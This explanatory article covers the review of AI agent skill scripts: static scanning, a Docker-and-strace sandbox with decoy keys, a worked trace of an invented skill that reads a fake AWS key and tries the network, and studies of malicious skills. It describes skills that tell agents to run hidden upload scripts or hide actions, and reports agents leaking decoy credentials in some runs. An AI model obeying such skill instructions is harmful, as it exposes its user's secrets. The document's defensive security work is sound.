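# Running Agent-Skill Scripts in a Sandbox: Checking Behaviour Against Declared Purpose, and Isolating Skills in Operation

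## What agent skills are and why their scripts are tested by running them

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, often with small programs beside them, that an AI agent loads when a task requires it. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a command line and a file system. The skill supplies know-how that the model lacks, such as how to fill in the fields of a PDF form or how one company deploys its software. The programs in the folder run with whatever access the agent has. A skill is therefore also software, often from a stranger, and whoever installs it needs a way to find out what it does.

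### The folder and how an agent loads it

Every skill is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md. Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, which defines the format, this file opens with a short header of named fields, followed by free-form instructions. The header must include a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024. The description should cover what the skill does and when an agent should use it. Optional fields include a licence, a note on what the skill needs in order to run, and an experimental list of tools that the agent may use without asking first. The folder can also hold any other files. By convention, programs go in `scripts/`, further documentation in `references/`, and templates or data in `assets/`.

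A skill's name, description and documentation make up its declared purpose. Nothing in the format ensures that the skill's programs behave as declared. The validation tool that accompanies the standard checks that the header is well formed and follows the naming rules.

Agents load a skill in three stages because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once (its context). At the start of a session, the agent reads the name and description of every installed skill, which take up about 100 tokens per skill. A token is a fragment of text about the length of a short word. When a request matches a description, the agent reads the rest of that skill's SKILL.md. It opens the skill's other files only if the instructions refer to them.

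Scripts are a special case because the model can run them without reading them. *Agent Skills*, the product documentation from Anthropic, which devised the format, describes a PDF skill with a bundled script for filling in forms. When the instructions mention such a script, the model runs it through the command line and receives only the output, such as "Validation passed", so the code never enters the context. Anthropic presents this as a way to save context space, and it does save space. However, unless someone tells the model to open the file first, it can judge the instructions and the output, but hardly the code.

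### How a script comes to have the user's access

Installing a skill usually means copying a folder. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a survey of skills on two marketplaces, explains that the skill then operates inside the agent's existing session, with the shell, files, network access and credentials the agent already has. Installation adds no privileges to the session, but it lets the skill direct how the agent uses the privileges it has.

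Suppose a developer starts an agent in a terminal where an environment variable, a named value passed to programs started from that terminal, holds an access key for a cloud service. The agent inherits the key, and normally so does any script it starts. The script can also open the developer's files and contact any host the developer could contact, without a password prompt. Red Hat likewise states in its March 2026 guidance that scripts run with the agent's permissions, which are often the user's own.

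Many agents look for skills in the project they are working on, so a user can get a skill by downloading a repository, without knowingly installing it. Agent Skills' *How to add skills support to your agent*, a guide for agent developers, suggests loading a project's skills only after the user has marked the project as trusted.

What a script can access also depends on the product that runs it. According to Anthropic, a skill in Claude Code, its coding agent, has the same network access as any other program on the user's computer. The same skill uploaded to the Claude API, which developers use to build applications, runs in a container with no network access and cannot install packages. In the claude.ai app, a skill may have full, partial or no network access, depending on the settings.

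Useful skills often need a lot of this access. Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* (2026) sorts the hundreds of skills used inside the company into nine categories. Some fetch business data with stored credentials, some roll out new versions of a service, and some find abandoned storage volumes and delete them once a user has confirmed. A rule against deleting files or using credentials would ban all of these. The reviewer instead has to check whether the script's behaviour fits the declared purpose of its skill.

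### From one company's feature to a shared standard

Anthropic introduced the format on 16 October 2025 in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* and published it as an open standard on 18 December. Pandey and colleagues cite two counts from a single marketplace, 15,082 skills in December 2025 and 73,193 a month later.

On 22 October 2026 Anthropic gave the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body it had founded with Block and OpenAI the year before. Under the terms described in Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), the foundation receives the name, logo, code repositories and web domain. David Soria Parra and Mahesh Murag lead the engineers who now maintain the standard. These engineers work at Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and elsewhere, but serve in a personal capacity. At the time of the transfer, more than 70 agent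 platforms supported skills, including ChatGPT, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. According to Angie Jones's *Agent Skills*, the foundation's account of the transfer, the headline figures of a million published skills and nearly 280 million installations come from one registry, skills.sh, over seven months.

At the time of the transfer, the proposed roadmap included security guidance for people who write and install skills. On the same day, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) also took in OpenSandbox, a platform from Alibaba for running AI agents and their code in isolation.

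Some skills in circulation are malicious. One earlier study confirmed 157 by running suspicious skills under observation. A million folders are too many to read by hand, so most checking begins with an automated scan of the files.

### What a static scan finds and what it leaves open

A static scan examines a skill's files without running them. The simplest scanners search for known patterns, such as a command that downloads a program or the path where access keys are usually stored. Others follow data through the code to check whether a value read from a credentials file reaches a function that sends it over the network. Some give the skill's whole folder to a language model. Static scanning is safe because no suspect code runs, and the pattern-based kind is fast. Static scans can also examine code that would seldom run.

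In *SkillsMetric* (August 2026), Chen, Ji and colleagues measured where this method stops working. Their scanner scores each skill from 0 to 100 on five tests: dangerous keywords, statistical oddities that suggest encoded content, data flows from secrets to the network, unusual combinations of software libraries, and mismatches between what the skill declares and what its code does. A score of 25 or more counts as a detection. They tried the scanner on 2,000 skills from a public collection, which they treated as harmless, and on 266 malicious skills they made themselves, mostly by inserting harmful code into real ones.

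The scanner caught 26 of the 28 skills built to steal data (93%), but none of the 11 built to destroy files on the host.

Theft is easier to recognise in code than destruction. A script that steals data reads a secret, perhaps encodes it, then sends it somewhere, and harmless skills rarely contain that whole sequence. The destructive samples used the standard commands for deleting folders and changing permissions, which any clean-up script uses too. They contacted no host, imported nothing odd and contained nothing encoded, so none of the five tests flagged them. Treating every deletion as suspicious would have swamped the reviewer with false alarms, and a command that deletes a user's projects has the same form as one that deletes a temporary folder.

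With only 11 samples, a scanner that catches a quarter of such skills would still miss all of them about one time in 24. The samples also reflect their makers' idea of an attack, and a language model reading the same files might flag that a PDF tool has no reason to delete projects. Chen and colleagues recommend review by a language model as the second layer, after static scanning, with a sandbox as the last. The reason the scanner caught none of the samples matters more than the count, because it would apply to any scanner that looks only at the form of commands.

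Even a very good reviewer can miss what a script does, because some of the facts are not in the skill's folder. A setting, an argument or the directory the script runs in may determine which directory it deletes, so the reviewer sees a variable instead of a path. Some of the code may also be missing. *Using scripts in skills*, the Agent Skills standard's guide for authors, shows scripts that list the packages they need, which a tool downloads when the script runs. A scan of the folder alone finds a package's name but not its contents. (The guide advises authors to fix the version so that a command behaves the same over time.) Chen and colleagues' scanner caught 8 of the 29 malicious samples they class as "remote script".

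Running a script shows which directory it deletes and which package it downloads on that occasion, but not what it would do with other input or on another day. A run's coverage is the share of the skill's possible behaviours that it exercises. Coverage is rarely complete, so a run that shows nothing suspicious is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

### What a run records: system calls

Programs normally use the disk and the network card by sending requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware and enforces permissions. Each request is called a system call. On Linux, `openat` opens a file, `execve` starts another program, `connect` opens a connection to a host and `unlinkat` removes a file. A Python function that deletes a folder and a shell command that does the same both make one removal call for each item.

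Reviewers record a script's requests to the kernel because the script can't read a file without making one, whatever language it is written in and however thoroughly its author has disguised the code. This record is called a trace. For a script that fills in PDF forms, a reviewer would expect the trace to show Python loading its libraries, then the script opening the form and writing a new PDF to the output folder. If the script also opened a private login key or tried to reach an unfamiliar host, its declared purpose would not explain that.

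Traces also miss calculations inside the program, because these make no system calls. A trace can show that a script read a file and later sent 4,000 bytes to a host, but not whether those bytes came from the file. Encryption makes this even harder to determine, because the message is already unreadable when the recorder captures it.

### What a container is made of

A sandbox is any environment that limits what a running program can reach. The usual sandbox for skills is a container, a group of processes with its own view of the machine. Linux containers rely mainly on three kernel features.

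Namespaces can give the processes in a container their own file tree, list of running processes, user accounts and network connections. If the network namespace has no link to the outside, the processes in it have no route to any other machine, and the container is network-free. Linux control groups limit memory, processor time and the number of processes, so a runaway script cannot use up the host's resources. System-call filters block requests that the program should never need to make, such as one to load new code into the kernel.

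The container still shares the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw could let a program escape through a system call that the filter allows. gVisor and micro virtual machines are two ways to reduce that exposure. Configuration is a more ordinary weakness. Operators often connect a host folder to the container so that the agent can work on real files, and a script with write permission there can delete everything in the folder, even without network access.

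### Two uses of a sandbox

People use the word "sandbox" for two kinds of environment, one for reviewing skills and one for operating them. In review, someone runs a skill to learn what it does, which security researchers call detonation if the skill is already under suspicion. The environment is disposable and records as much as possible, and the reviewer adds bait such as decoy credentials, which are fake keys whose theft is easy to spot. In operation, an organisation has already approved the skill and runs it in a sandbox to limit the damage from mistakes. Ideally, this sandbox holds nothing valuable beyond what the task needs. The Claude API's network-free container is of this second kind, because it applies the same limits to all skills without assessing whether they are safe.

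The two jobs conflict over network access. In operation, a refused connection means that the control has worked, but in review it can hide part of a script's behaviour, because a script that fails to fetch its second half never shows what that half does. Chen and colleagues met a version of this problem when they had AI agents carry out their malicious skills in a container with decoy credentials and an isolated network. Of 266 runs with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 30 failed because of the isolation. A reviewer can instead supply a monitored connection, which adds some risk, or an imitation server, which loses some realism.

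In the same experiment, Gemini leaked the decoy credential in 12 of 236 completed runs, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 1 of 150. The models received different sets of skills, so these figures don't rank them fairly. They do show that an agent can receive a malicious skill without completing the theft, since it may refuse or stop halfway. A reviewer can run a bundled script directly to see what the code does when nothing intervenes. Running the whole skill through an agent shows only what that agent did on that occasion, but it can also reveal harm that comes from the written instructions alone.

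Skills need both review and confinement. A skill that passed review may have behaviour that no test run triggered, and Anthropic warns that even a trustworthy skill can become unsafe if something it depends on changes later. Confinement has to leave the script enough access to do its work. A script in a container without network access can still damage the document it was supposed to edit, or return a false result that the agent then acts on.

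## Checking one skill by hand: Anthropic's review checklist worked through

Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise*, a guide for administrators, has a table of seven risk indicators and an eight-step checklist for companies that want to review a skill before their staff use it. One step is to run the skill's scripts in a sandbox, but the guide does not explain how to build the sandbox or what to record. A small invented skill shows what this step involves.

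### The risk table and the eight checks

The table gives each indicator a level of concern. Five are high:

- scripts of any kind
- instructions to ignore safety rules or hide actions from the user
- references to tools on an MCP server (the Model Context Protocol is a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools and data)
- web addresses or network calls
- passwords or keys written into the files

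File paths outside the skill's folder and instructions to use tools such as the command line are of medium concern. Any script counts as high concern, so the table does little to rank skills that contain code.

The eight checks, in short, are:

1. Read everything in the folder.
2. Run the scripts in a sandbox and compare the results with the description.
3. Look for instructions that would turn the agent against its user.
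4. Search for network calls.
5. Search for passwords and keys.
6. List the commands and tools that the skill tells the agent to use.
7. Confirm that web addresses lead to the expected domains.
8. Look for instructions that collect sensitive data and send it elsewhere.

Only the second check requires running the skill's code. Anthropic's Enterprise plans include an automated scan of uploaded skills at no extra cost, but the company tells customers to complete the checklist anyway. Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* states that a pass does not guarantee safety. The scan will not catch a skill that does something unintended without being malicious.

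### The expected-behaviour list

The invented skill is called `csv-summary`. A CSV file is a table stored as plain text, with commas between the values. According to its description, the skill counts the rows in the file and gives the minimum, maximum and mean of each numeric column. The agent's instructions, in SKILL.md, are to run `scripts/summarise.py` with two arguments, the name of the CSV file to read and the name of the summary file to write.

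The reviewer first writes down what a script with this purpose should need. It is best to do so before reading the code, because someone who has just read a call to a web server may start to think of reasons for it. For `csv-summary` the expected-behaviour list is short:

| Kind of access | Expected | Needs an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Files read | The table, and Python's own files | Any other file of the user's |
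| Files written | The summary | A change to the table or to anything else |
| Processes | Python alone | A shell, a download program or any other child process |
| Network | None | Any connection or search for a host's address |
| Secrets in files or environment variables | None | Any use of a key |

A well-written script makes this list easy to write. *Write a safe, self-contained script*, a lesson for skill authors, gives the example of a program that checks a report. The program reads the one file named in its command and prints any errors. It does not search the folder, install packages, use the network or read environment variables.

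Other skills need longer lists. A skill that deploys software would have to contact a server and use a credential, so its list would name both. The reviewer would then expect connections to that server and need an explanation for any others.

### The container

The reviewer now builds a container in which the script can do everything on the list and very little else. Docker, a program for running containers, starts them from a prepared file tree called an image. The command below uses an image called `skill-review:1`, built earlier, which contains Python and the recording program strace. The reviewer's working folder has four subfolders: `skill` holds the skill, `decoys` the fake credentials, `work` the table, and `trace` will hold the recording. User 10001 must be able to write to `work` and `trace`.

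```
docker run --name csv-review --pull never \
  --network none \
  --read-only --tmpfs /tmp:rw,noexec,nosuid,size=64m \
  --user 10001:10001 --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --memory 512m --memory-swap 512m --cpus 1 \
  --pids-limit 64 --ulimit cpu=30 --ulimit fsize=50000000 \
  --mount type=bind,src="$PWD/skill",dst=/skill,readonly \
  --mount type=bind,src="$PWD/decoys",dst=/home/review,readonly \
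  --mount type=bind,src="$PWD/work",dst=/work \
  --mount type=bind,src="$PWD/trace",dst=/trace \
  --workdir /work --env HOME=/home/review \
  --env AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY=DECOY-c2e80b \
  skill-review:1 \
  timeout --signal=KILL 60 \
  strace -f -yy -s 256 -o /trace/run1.log \
  python3 /skill/scripts/summarise.py sales.csv summary.md
```

**Image and network.** `--name` labels the container so the reviewer can find it afterwards, and `--pull never` makes Docker use the local image or stop with an error. According to Docker's *None network driver*, `--network none` leaves the container with only a loopback device, through which its own processes can communicate with each other.

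**Files.** `--read-only` stops the script from changing the container's own file tree. Many programs need to write temporary files, so `--tmpfs` supplies a 64-megabyte scratch folder in memory, whose contents disappear when the container stops. The `noexec` setting blocks programs stored there from starting, and `nosuid` disables file markings that would let a program run with the privileges of the file's owner.

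**Privileges.** Containers run as root, the administrator account, unless the image or the command names another user. In a default Docker set-up, root inside the container is the same user as root on the host, so a program that escapes could act as root there. `--user` therefore sets an ordinary user number. Linux divides root's powers into units called capabilities, and `--cap-drop ALL` removes all of them. `no-new-privileges` prevents the script from gaining powers later, so commands such as `sudo` stop working, according to Docker's `run` reference.

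**Resources.** By default, a container can use as much memory and processor time as the host will give it, according to Docker's *Resource constraints*. With `--memory` alone, this script could use another 512 megabytes of swap space on disk if the host has it, so `--memory-swap` is set to the same figure to prevent that. `--cpus` limits the script to one processor's worth of computing, and `--pids-limit` caps the number of processes it can run at once. `--ulimit nproc` looks similar but counts a user's processes across all containers, so one review could use up another's allowance. `fsize` limits each file, including the recording, to 50 million bytes.

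**Time.** The `timeout` program inside the container kills the run after 60 seconds, and when it exits, the kernel ends whatever else is still running in the container. Two Docker options look similar but don't limit the length of a run. `--ulimit cpu=30` limits each process to 30 seconds of processor time, and a script that is waiting uses almost none. `--stop-timeout` sets how long Docker waits for a container to exit after asking it to stop.

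**Mounts and decoys.** Each `--mount` connects a folder on the host to a path in the container. The script can read the skill and the decoys but cannot alter them. `--workdir` starts the script in the folder with the table, so the short file names in the command work. `HOME` makes the decoy folder look like the user's home folder.

The decoy folder has a fake key in `.aws/credentials`, where programs for Amazon's cloud service normally look for keys. A second fake key is in an environment variable. The two have different values, so if one turns up somewhere, the reviewer knows where it came from. In a real review, decoys should have the length and format of genuine keys, since a program may check these before using a key, but they should never be working keys.

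A container still shares the host's kernel, so it is safer to run the command in a disposable virtual machine than on a computer that holds real credentials.

### Recording the run

The recorder, strace, starts the script and logs each system call with its arguments and result. It uses ptrace, a kernel facility that lets one process watch and control another. Older advice is to give a container extra privileges so that strace can work, but this would weaken the sandbox while it holds suspect code.

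Evans (2020), in *Why strace doesn't work in Docker*, explains why such advice helped. Docker's system-call filter blocked ptrace, and adding the `SYS_PTRACE` capability also made Docker relax the filter. Strace did not need the capability to trace its user's own processes. Docker 19.03 removed the block for kernels newer than 4.8, and Docker's description of the current filter confirms that it blocks ptrace only on kernels before 4.8. The command above therefore leaves the default filter in place.

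The kernel also has its own rules for tracing, set out in the *ptrace(2)* manual page. A process may trace another without special privileges if both run as the same user and group and the tracer has at least the capabilities of the process it traces. Strace and the script meet these conditions because both run as user 10001 with no capabilities. Yama, a security module on many Linux systems, by default also requires the traced process to be a descendant of the tracer, which the script is because strace starts it. Two stricter Yama settings would stop the recording. The setting belongs to the kernel, so the reviewer has to check it on the host.

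Four strace options control what is recorded and where it is saved. `-f` follows child processes. Without it, the record would omit anything done by a shell that the script started. `-yy` prints the path of each open file and the details of each network connection instead of only a number. `-s 256` keeps up to 256 bytes of any text passed in a call, because the default of 32 would cut off most messages. `-o` saves the record to a file.

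Strace can also record only chosen groups of calls, such as those that name files or use the network. Its manual page, *strace(1)*, warns against drawing conclusions from such a subset, so it is better to record everything and filter the file afterwards.

A full record is long because Python opens many files before it runs the first line of a script. Some of this activity looks odd. For instance, Python may try to save compiled copies of its modules in system folders, which fails because the file tree is read-only. The reviewer can identify this activity with a control run that uses the same command but an empty Python script. Whatever appears in both records most likely comes from Python.

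The trace needs a second kind of evidence beside it. Before and after the run, the reviewer computes a checksum of every file in `work`, a short string that changes if the file's contents change. Comparing the two lists shows at once whether the script created, altered or deleted anything. (Anthropic recommends keeping checksums of the reviewed skill as well, so that the organisation can confirm at deployment that it has the same version.)

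Docker's command for this kind of comparison, `docker diff`, lists the files added, changed or deleted in a container since it was created. It covers only the container's file tree, which the script cannot change here because of `--read-only`, and ignores mounted folders such as `work`. It is useful if the reviewer repeats the run without `--read-only` to see what the script does when its writes succeed. The commands here leave out `--rm`, which would delete the container when it finished.

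Strace cannot show whether the script read the fake key in `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY`. The kernel copies environment variables into a program's memory when it starts, and the program can read them there without a system call. Strace can show the key's value if the script later writes it to a file or tries to send it unencrypted, which is why the decoy has a distinctive value.

Strace also runs inside the container as the same user as the script, so a hostile script could interfere with the recording. According to its manual, a child process can also escape tracing. This set-up suits a first look at a skill, but if the reviewer already believes the code is hostile, the recorder should run outside the container.

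### Reading the trace

The test table, `sales.csv`, has one numeric column, `units`, with the values 10, 20 and 60. The reviewer can work out the right answer without the script. There are three rows, the minimum is 10, the maximum is 60 and the mean is 30.

After the run `summary.md` contains exactly those figures. The script has reported no error, and its exit status is 0, the usual sign of success. The checksums show one new file and no change to the table. The trace, without the lines that also appear in the control run and slightly shortened, reads:

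```
9 execve("/usr/local/bin/python3", ["python3", "/skill/scripts/summarise.py", "sales.csv", "summary.md"], ...) = 0
9 openat(AT_FDCWD</work>, "sales.csv", O_RDONLY|O_CLOEXEC) = 3</work/sales.csv>
9 read(3</work/sales.csv>, "region,units\nNorth,10\nSouth,20\nWest,60\n", ...) = 39
9 openat(AT_FDCWD</work>, "summary.md", O_WRONLY|O_CREAT|O_TRUNC|O_CLOEXEC, 0666) = 3</work/summary.md>
9 write(3</work/summary.md>, "rows: 3\nunits: min 10, max 60, mean 30.0\n", 41) = 41
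9 openat(AT_FDCWD</work>, "/home/review/.aws/credentials", O_RDONLY|O_CLOEXEC) = 3</home/review/.aws/credentials>
9 read(3</home/review/.aws/credentials>, "[default]\naws_secret_access_key = DECOY-7f3a91\n", ...) = 47
9 openat(AT_FDCWD</work>, "/etc/resolv.conf", O_RDONLY|O_CLOEXEC) = 3</etc/resolv.conf>
9 connect(3<UDP:[41877]>, {sa_family=AF_INET, sin_port=htons(53), sin_addr=inet_addr("192.0.2.53")}, 16) = -1 ENETUNREACH (Network is unreachable)
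9 exit_group(0) = ?
```

Each line lists the process number, the system call, its arguments and, after the equals sign, its result. A result of -1 means the call failed. All the lines have the same process number, so no child process appears.

The first five lines match the expected-behaviour list. Python starts, and the script reads all 39 bytes of the table and writes a 41-byte summary. If the script had stopped there, the reviewer would have had nothing to question.

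The script then opens the decoy credentials file and reads all of it, including the fake key. Summarising a CSV doesn't require a cloud key. Next it opens `/etc/resolv.conf`, which lists the DNS servers used to look up host addresses, and tries to reach one of them on port 53, the standard DNS port. The container has no network, so the kernel rejects the attempt. The script ignores the error and exits normally.

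### Why a correct summary is not enough

In the sandbox step, Anthropic asks reviewers to "confirm outputs align with the Skill's description". On a narrow reading, `csv-summary` passes because the summary it outputs is correct. But the step's heading mentions the script's behaviour, which is broader, and the reviewer should check that.

An attacker has good reason to make the visible result correct, because users would soon remove a skill that failed at its task, while one that produces good summaries may stay installed for months. The harm in a skill like this one is a side effect, so checking the output more carefully would not reveal it.

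The checks that rely on reading might well have caught this script too. If its author had written the network call in plain Python, a search for common networking functions would have found it in seconds. Running the code helps more with long scripts, where a search may find dozens of network functions in bundled libraries and the reviewer wants to know which ones this task uses.

### Accept, ask or reject

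The reviewer should reject `csv-summary` because the script read a secret unrelated to its declared purpose and then tried to use the network, which that purpose does not require either. The trace does not prove that the script meant to send the key, because it ended before any data could leave, but a reviewer can refuse a skill without proving theft. If the skill came from a public marketplace, the trace is also worth sending to the marketplace's operators.

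Other differences would justify a milder response. If the script had left the credentials alone and only tried to look up a host's address, it might have been checking for a new version or sending usage statistics. The reviewer could ask the author about the call, and the author could remove or document it. A script that looks for a settings file under its own name in the user's home folder is probably reading preferences, though its documentation should mention the file. If the script had opened only time-zone data or language settings, the reviewer could add these to the list and accept the skill.

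Asking the author doesn't settle whether the skill is acceptable, because the `csv-summary` author could reply by adding a sentence to the description saying that the skill checks cloud credentials. The behaviour would then match the declared purpose, but the organisation would still have no reason to give its keys to a tool that summarises tables. A match shows that the description is accurate, and the organisation has to decide separately whether to allow the behaviour.

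Acceptance also depends on how much of the script the run exercised, and one small, tidy table exercises very little. *Write a safe, self-contained script* recommends trying cases such as a missing file, invalid contents and a file name with spaces. For a CSV script, the reviewer could add an empty table, missing values and a very large file. Each case may run code that the first run didn't reach, so each needs its own trace.

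### What a run without a network hides

In the run above, the lack of a network kept the fake key in the container and still left a record of the attempt. But the trace does not contain the name of the host the script was looking up, because the kernel refused the connection before the script could send its DNS query. (If the script had used a numeric address, that address would have appeared.) The trace also does not show what the script would have sent, or what it would have done with a reply.

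Simulated network services can recover part of this. INetSim imitates common internet services, including web, mail and file servers and the system that translates host names into addresses. The standard textbook *Practical Malware Analysis* (Sikorski and Honig, 2012) calls it the best free tool for the purpose. The reviewer runs INetSim in a second container or virtual machine, connects it to the review container through a private network with no route to the outside, and directs all of the review container's address lookups to INetSim. Only the `--network none` option in the Docker command changes.

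In the invented case, INetSim's log might show the script looking up the address of `csv-stats.example` and then sending that host a message containing `DECOY-7f3a91`. This is the fake key from the credentials file, not the one in the environment variable.

The imitation can fail when the script uses an encrypted connection. Web servers prove their identity with a certificate that names the site. Netresec's *Installing a Fake Internet with INetSim and PolarProxy* explains that INetSim presents the same certificate for every site. A program that checks the name may therefore stop, leaving the host's name in the log but not the message. Netresec's remedy is a second program, PolarProxy, which creates a matching certificate for each site. The review image must trust those certificates.

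Simulated services also return made-up responses, so a script that expects to download a particular program from its author's server will not behave normally if it receives a stock web page instead. Connecting it to the real server through a monitored link would show more, but the reviewer would then be running whatever the server sent, and the server's owner might notice the test.

### Checking the sandbox itself

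A tool with "sandbox" in its name may not confine anything. *Skill Sandbox* is a skill listed on ClawHub, a public registry of skills for the OpenClaw agent. It runs other skills and reports their network access, file writes, child processes and reading of environment variables. According to its listing, it can run any skill "safely without risking your agent's data or credentials".

The registry's automated auditor, ClawScan, gave the tool a warning on 10 May 2026. ClawHub reported that the tool runs by default in a mode called "observe", which logs what a skill does without restricting it. A malicious skill tested that way could read and write files and use the network with all the tester's permissions. ClawScan based its warning on the tool's files and did not run it, but the tool's own documentation is clear that "observe" is the default and that the tool is not a true sandbox at the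 operating-system level.

Another ClawHub audit of the same tool found that observe mode used the tester's real environment variables, including any keys in them, unless the tester chose an option to supply fake ones. The tool's monitor could also miss some network operations and some reads of environment variables. Both audits found the tool's purpose legitimate and recommended running unknown skills in a container or virtual machine. A user who believed the listing and tested a suspect skill on a work computer would have taken the risk that the test was meant to avoid.

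Docker can be misleading in a similar way, because a few options remove most of its protection. `--privileged` gives a container nearly all the powers of the host, and Docker warns that such a container is not securely sandboxed. Mounting Docker's control socket, the file programs use to send Docker commands, lets anything in the container start new containers with any level of access. Both options appear in ordinary set-up instructions because some tools need them.

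The reviewer can test a sandbox before trusting it by running a harmless script that tries everything the sandbox should prevent or record. In the container described here, connecting to a numeric address should fail with "Network is unreachable", and writing to a system folder should also fail. If the script tries to wait for two minutes, the sandbox should stop it after one. Reading a decoy should succeed and appear in the trace. The script should also start a child process that opens a file, and the trace should show that file beside a different process number. If it doesn't, the recorder is missing child processes, and a clean trace of a real skill might only mean that the skill did its work in a child process.

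## The study that ran 4,287 suspicious skills in containers

The procedure used on `csv-summary` also works on thousands of skills, if a program starts the runs and collects the records. In *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied it to real skills from two public registries. They ran the suspicious ones in containers with decoy credentials and compared each skill's behaviour with its documentation. They judged 157 skills malicious, and other researchers now use those skills to test scanners.

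### From 98,380 skills to 157

| Stage | Skills | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Collected in January 2026 | 98,380 | |
| Matched a suspicious pattern in a static scan | 4,287 | 4.4% |
| Did something suspicious when run | 762 | 17.8% |
| Confirmed as malicious by two reviewers | 157 | 20.6% |

The registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, list skills that their authors keep in public code repositories. The static scan looked for 14 patterns, such as code that reads keys from environment variables, code that sends data to an outside host, and commands that download a program and immediately run it. A language model, GPT-5.2, also checked each SKILL.md for instructions that override the user, hide from the user or push the agent towards unsafe actions. Any skill with at least one match became a candidate.

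Liu and colleagues classed the 94,093 skills without a match as likely benign and did not run them in the sandbox. Pandey and colleagues, who ran marketplace skills without such a selection, point out that the sandbox runs therefore covered only 4.4% of the collection. None of the 14 patterns concerns file deletion, so a skill that only destroyed data would have reached the sandbox only if it happened to match a pattern for some other reason. Chen and colleagues' scanner missed this kind of skill every time.

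### The containers

Each candidate ran in a Docker container with Ubuntu 22.04, Python 3.10 and Node.js 18, which runs JavaScript programs. The container had 2 GB of memory and stopped after 60 seconds. Three tools kept records:

- tcpdump captured network traffic, and went on for 10 seconds after the run ended.
- strace logged system calls, including those of child processes, but only calls that name a file or use the network.
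- auditd, the Linux audit service, logged changes to files.

The decoys were fake login keys and fake keys for online services, under names that begin with `AWS_`, `API_`, `SECRET_` or `TOKEN_`.

The narrow strace setting keeps thousands of records to a manageable size, but the resulting trace can show only that a script opened a credentials file, not whether it read the file. Evidence that a key left the container therefore has to come from tcpdump. If the script encrypts its traffic, tcpdump alone shows only where the data went and how much was sent.

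The paper does not make clear how much network access the skills had. Its appendix specifies Docker's bridge network, which normally gives a container a route to the internet, while its ethics statement says the researchers monitored outgoing traffic and never forwarded it. Both could be true if a firewall on the host blocked the traffic. But most programs send data only after the other side has answered, so a script behind such a firewall would rarely send a decoy key. The study nevertheless reports capturing keys as they were sent, so perhaps a local server answered in place of the real ones. Network access matters here because the most common technique in the confirmed skills was to download and run an outside program. Without a real connection, the reviewers would have seen the download command but not the program.

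### Starting the skills and judging the records

Liu and colleagues started each skill in three ways. They used the entry points named in its documentation. They had GPT-5.2 write three requests (one typical, one unusual and one hostile) based on the skill's name, description and entry points. They also repeated the run three to five times with different inputs.

A skill went to the reviewers if it did any of the following:

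- sent a decoy credential to an outside host
- contacted an undocumented domain or sent unexpected data
- decoded hidden code and ran it
- used administrator powers without an evident reason

Two of the paper's authors then separately examined all 762 such skills. Each read the logs, inspected the flagged code, compared the documented functions with the observed ones, and gave a verdict with a confidence of 1 to 3. A skill counted as malicious only if both reviewers judged it malicious with a confidence of at least 2 ("probable").

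The reviewers did not confirm the other 605, most of which were harmless tools for sensitive work, such as password managers and programs for testing a network's defences. Four in five alarms from the sandbox were therefore unconfirmed, even though a static scan had already selected the skills. A password manager can produce much the same trace as a program that steals passwords, so the reviewers needed the declared purpose to tell them apart.

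The reviewers agreed in 94.5% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.89. They disagreed on nine skills and settled these with further evidence, such as network captures. These figures can't all refer to the 762 skills, because nine disagreements among 762 would mean 98.8% agreement. Nine disagreements at 94.5% agreement imply a group of about 160, close to the number of confirmed skills, so the agreement rate is probably weak evidence of how well the reviewers did the harder job of clearing the other 605.

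### Shadow features

Liu and colleagues use the term "shadow feature" for something a skill does that nobody could infer from its public documentation. Both reviewers had to reach that conclusion separately, and they agreed 91.4% of the time. This is the study's direct measure of mismatch with declared purpose. Of the 157 confirmed skills, 115 (73.2%) had at least one shadow feature. The features were of these types:

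| Type of shadow feature | Share of all shadow features |
|---|---|
| Undocumented network hosts | 47.2% |
| Behaviour that starts only under certain conditions | 18.4% |
| Disguised code | 11.0% |
| Instructions hidden in comments or markup | 6.7% |
| Other, such as silent changes to files and covert logging | 16.7% |

Connections to undocumented hosts are easy to catch with an expected-behaviour list, because a trace shows them clearly. One malicious skill for making slides was a copy of a legitimate one with three added lines. These told the agent to run a "backup" script, which uploaded the user's file to an outside server. Reading the code might also have caught this, but the connection would stand out in a trace because a slide tool has no need for that host.

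The other 42 skills had no shadow features, so a careful reader could have inferred what they did from the documentation. A reviewer who checked only whether behaviour matched the description would have passed them. Someone still has to decide whether the described behaviour is acceptable, just as they would if an author added credential checks to the description of `csv-summary`.

According to the paper's abstract, shadow features appear in 0% of basic attacks and 100% of advanced ones. By definition, a skill is basic only if it has no shadow features and advanced only if it has some, so these percentages are not evidence that more skilled attackers hide more.

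Liu and colleagues also say that comparing documentation with behaviour is the most productive way to detect malicious skills, because honest developers have no reason to hide functions. But they give no count of shadow features in harmless skills, and developers leave things out of documentation for many reasons. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) examined why five scanners blocked harmless skills. In 345 of the findings they analysed, the scanner had flagged a mismatch between a skill's declared scope and its behaviour. The mismatch was real in 43% of these, so a mismatch alone does not show malice. Some skills, for example, claimed more functions than they had or had broader permissions than they needed.

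### How reliable the 157 labels are

Liu and colleagues report that their method has a precision of 99.6%, meaning that 99.6% of the skills it flags are malicious. They measured this on 300 skills, half from the 157 they had already confirmed as malicious and half from those that had matched no pattern in the static scan. The two reviewers read and ran the skills in the second half to check that they were harmless, and replaced 12 on which they disagreed.

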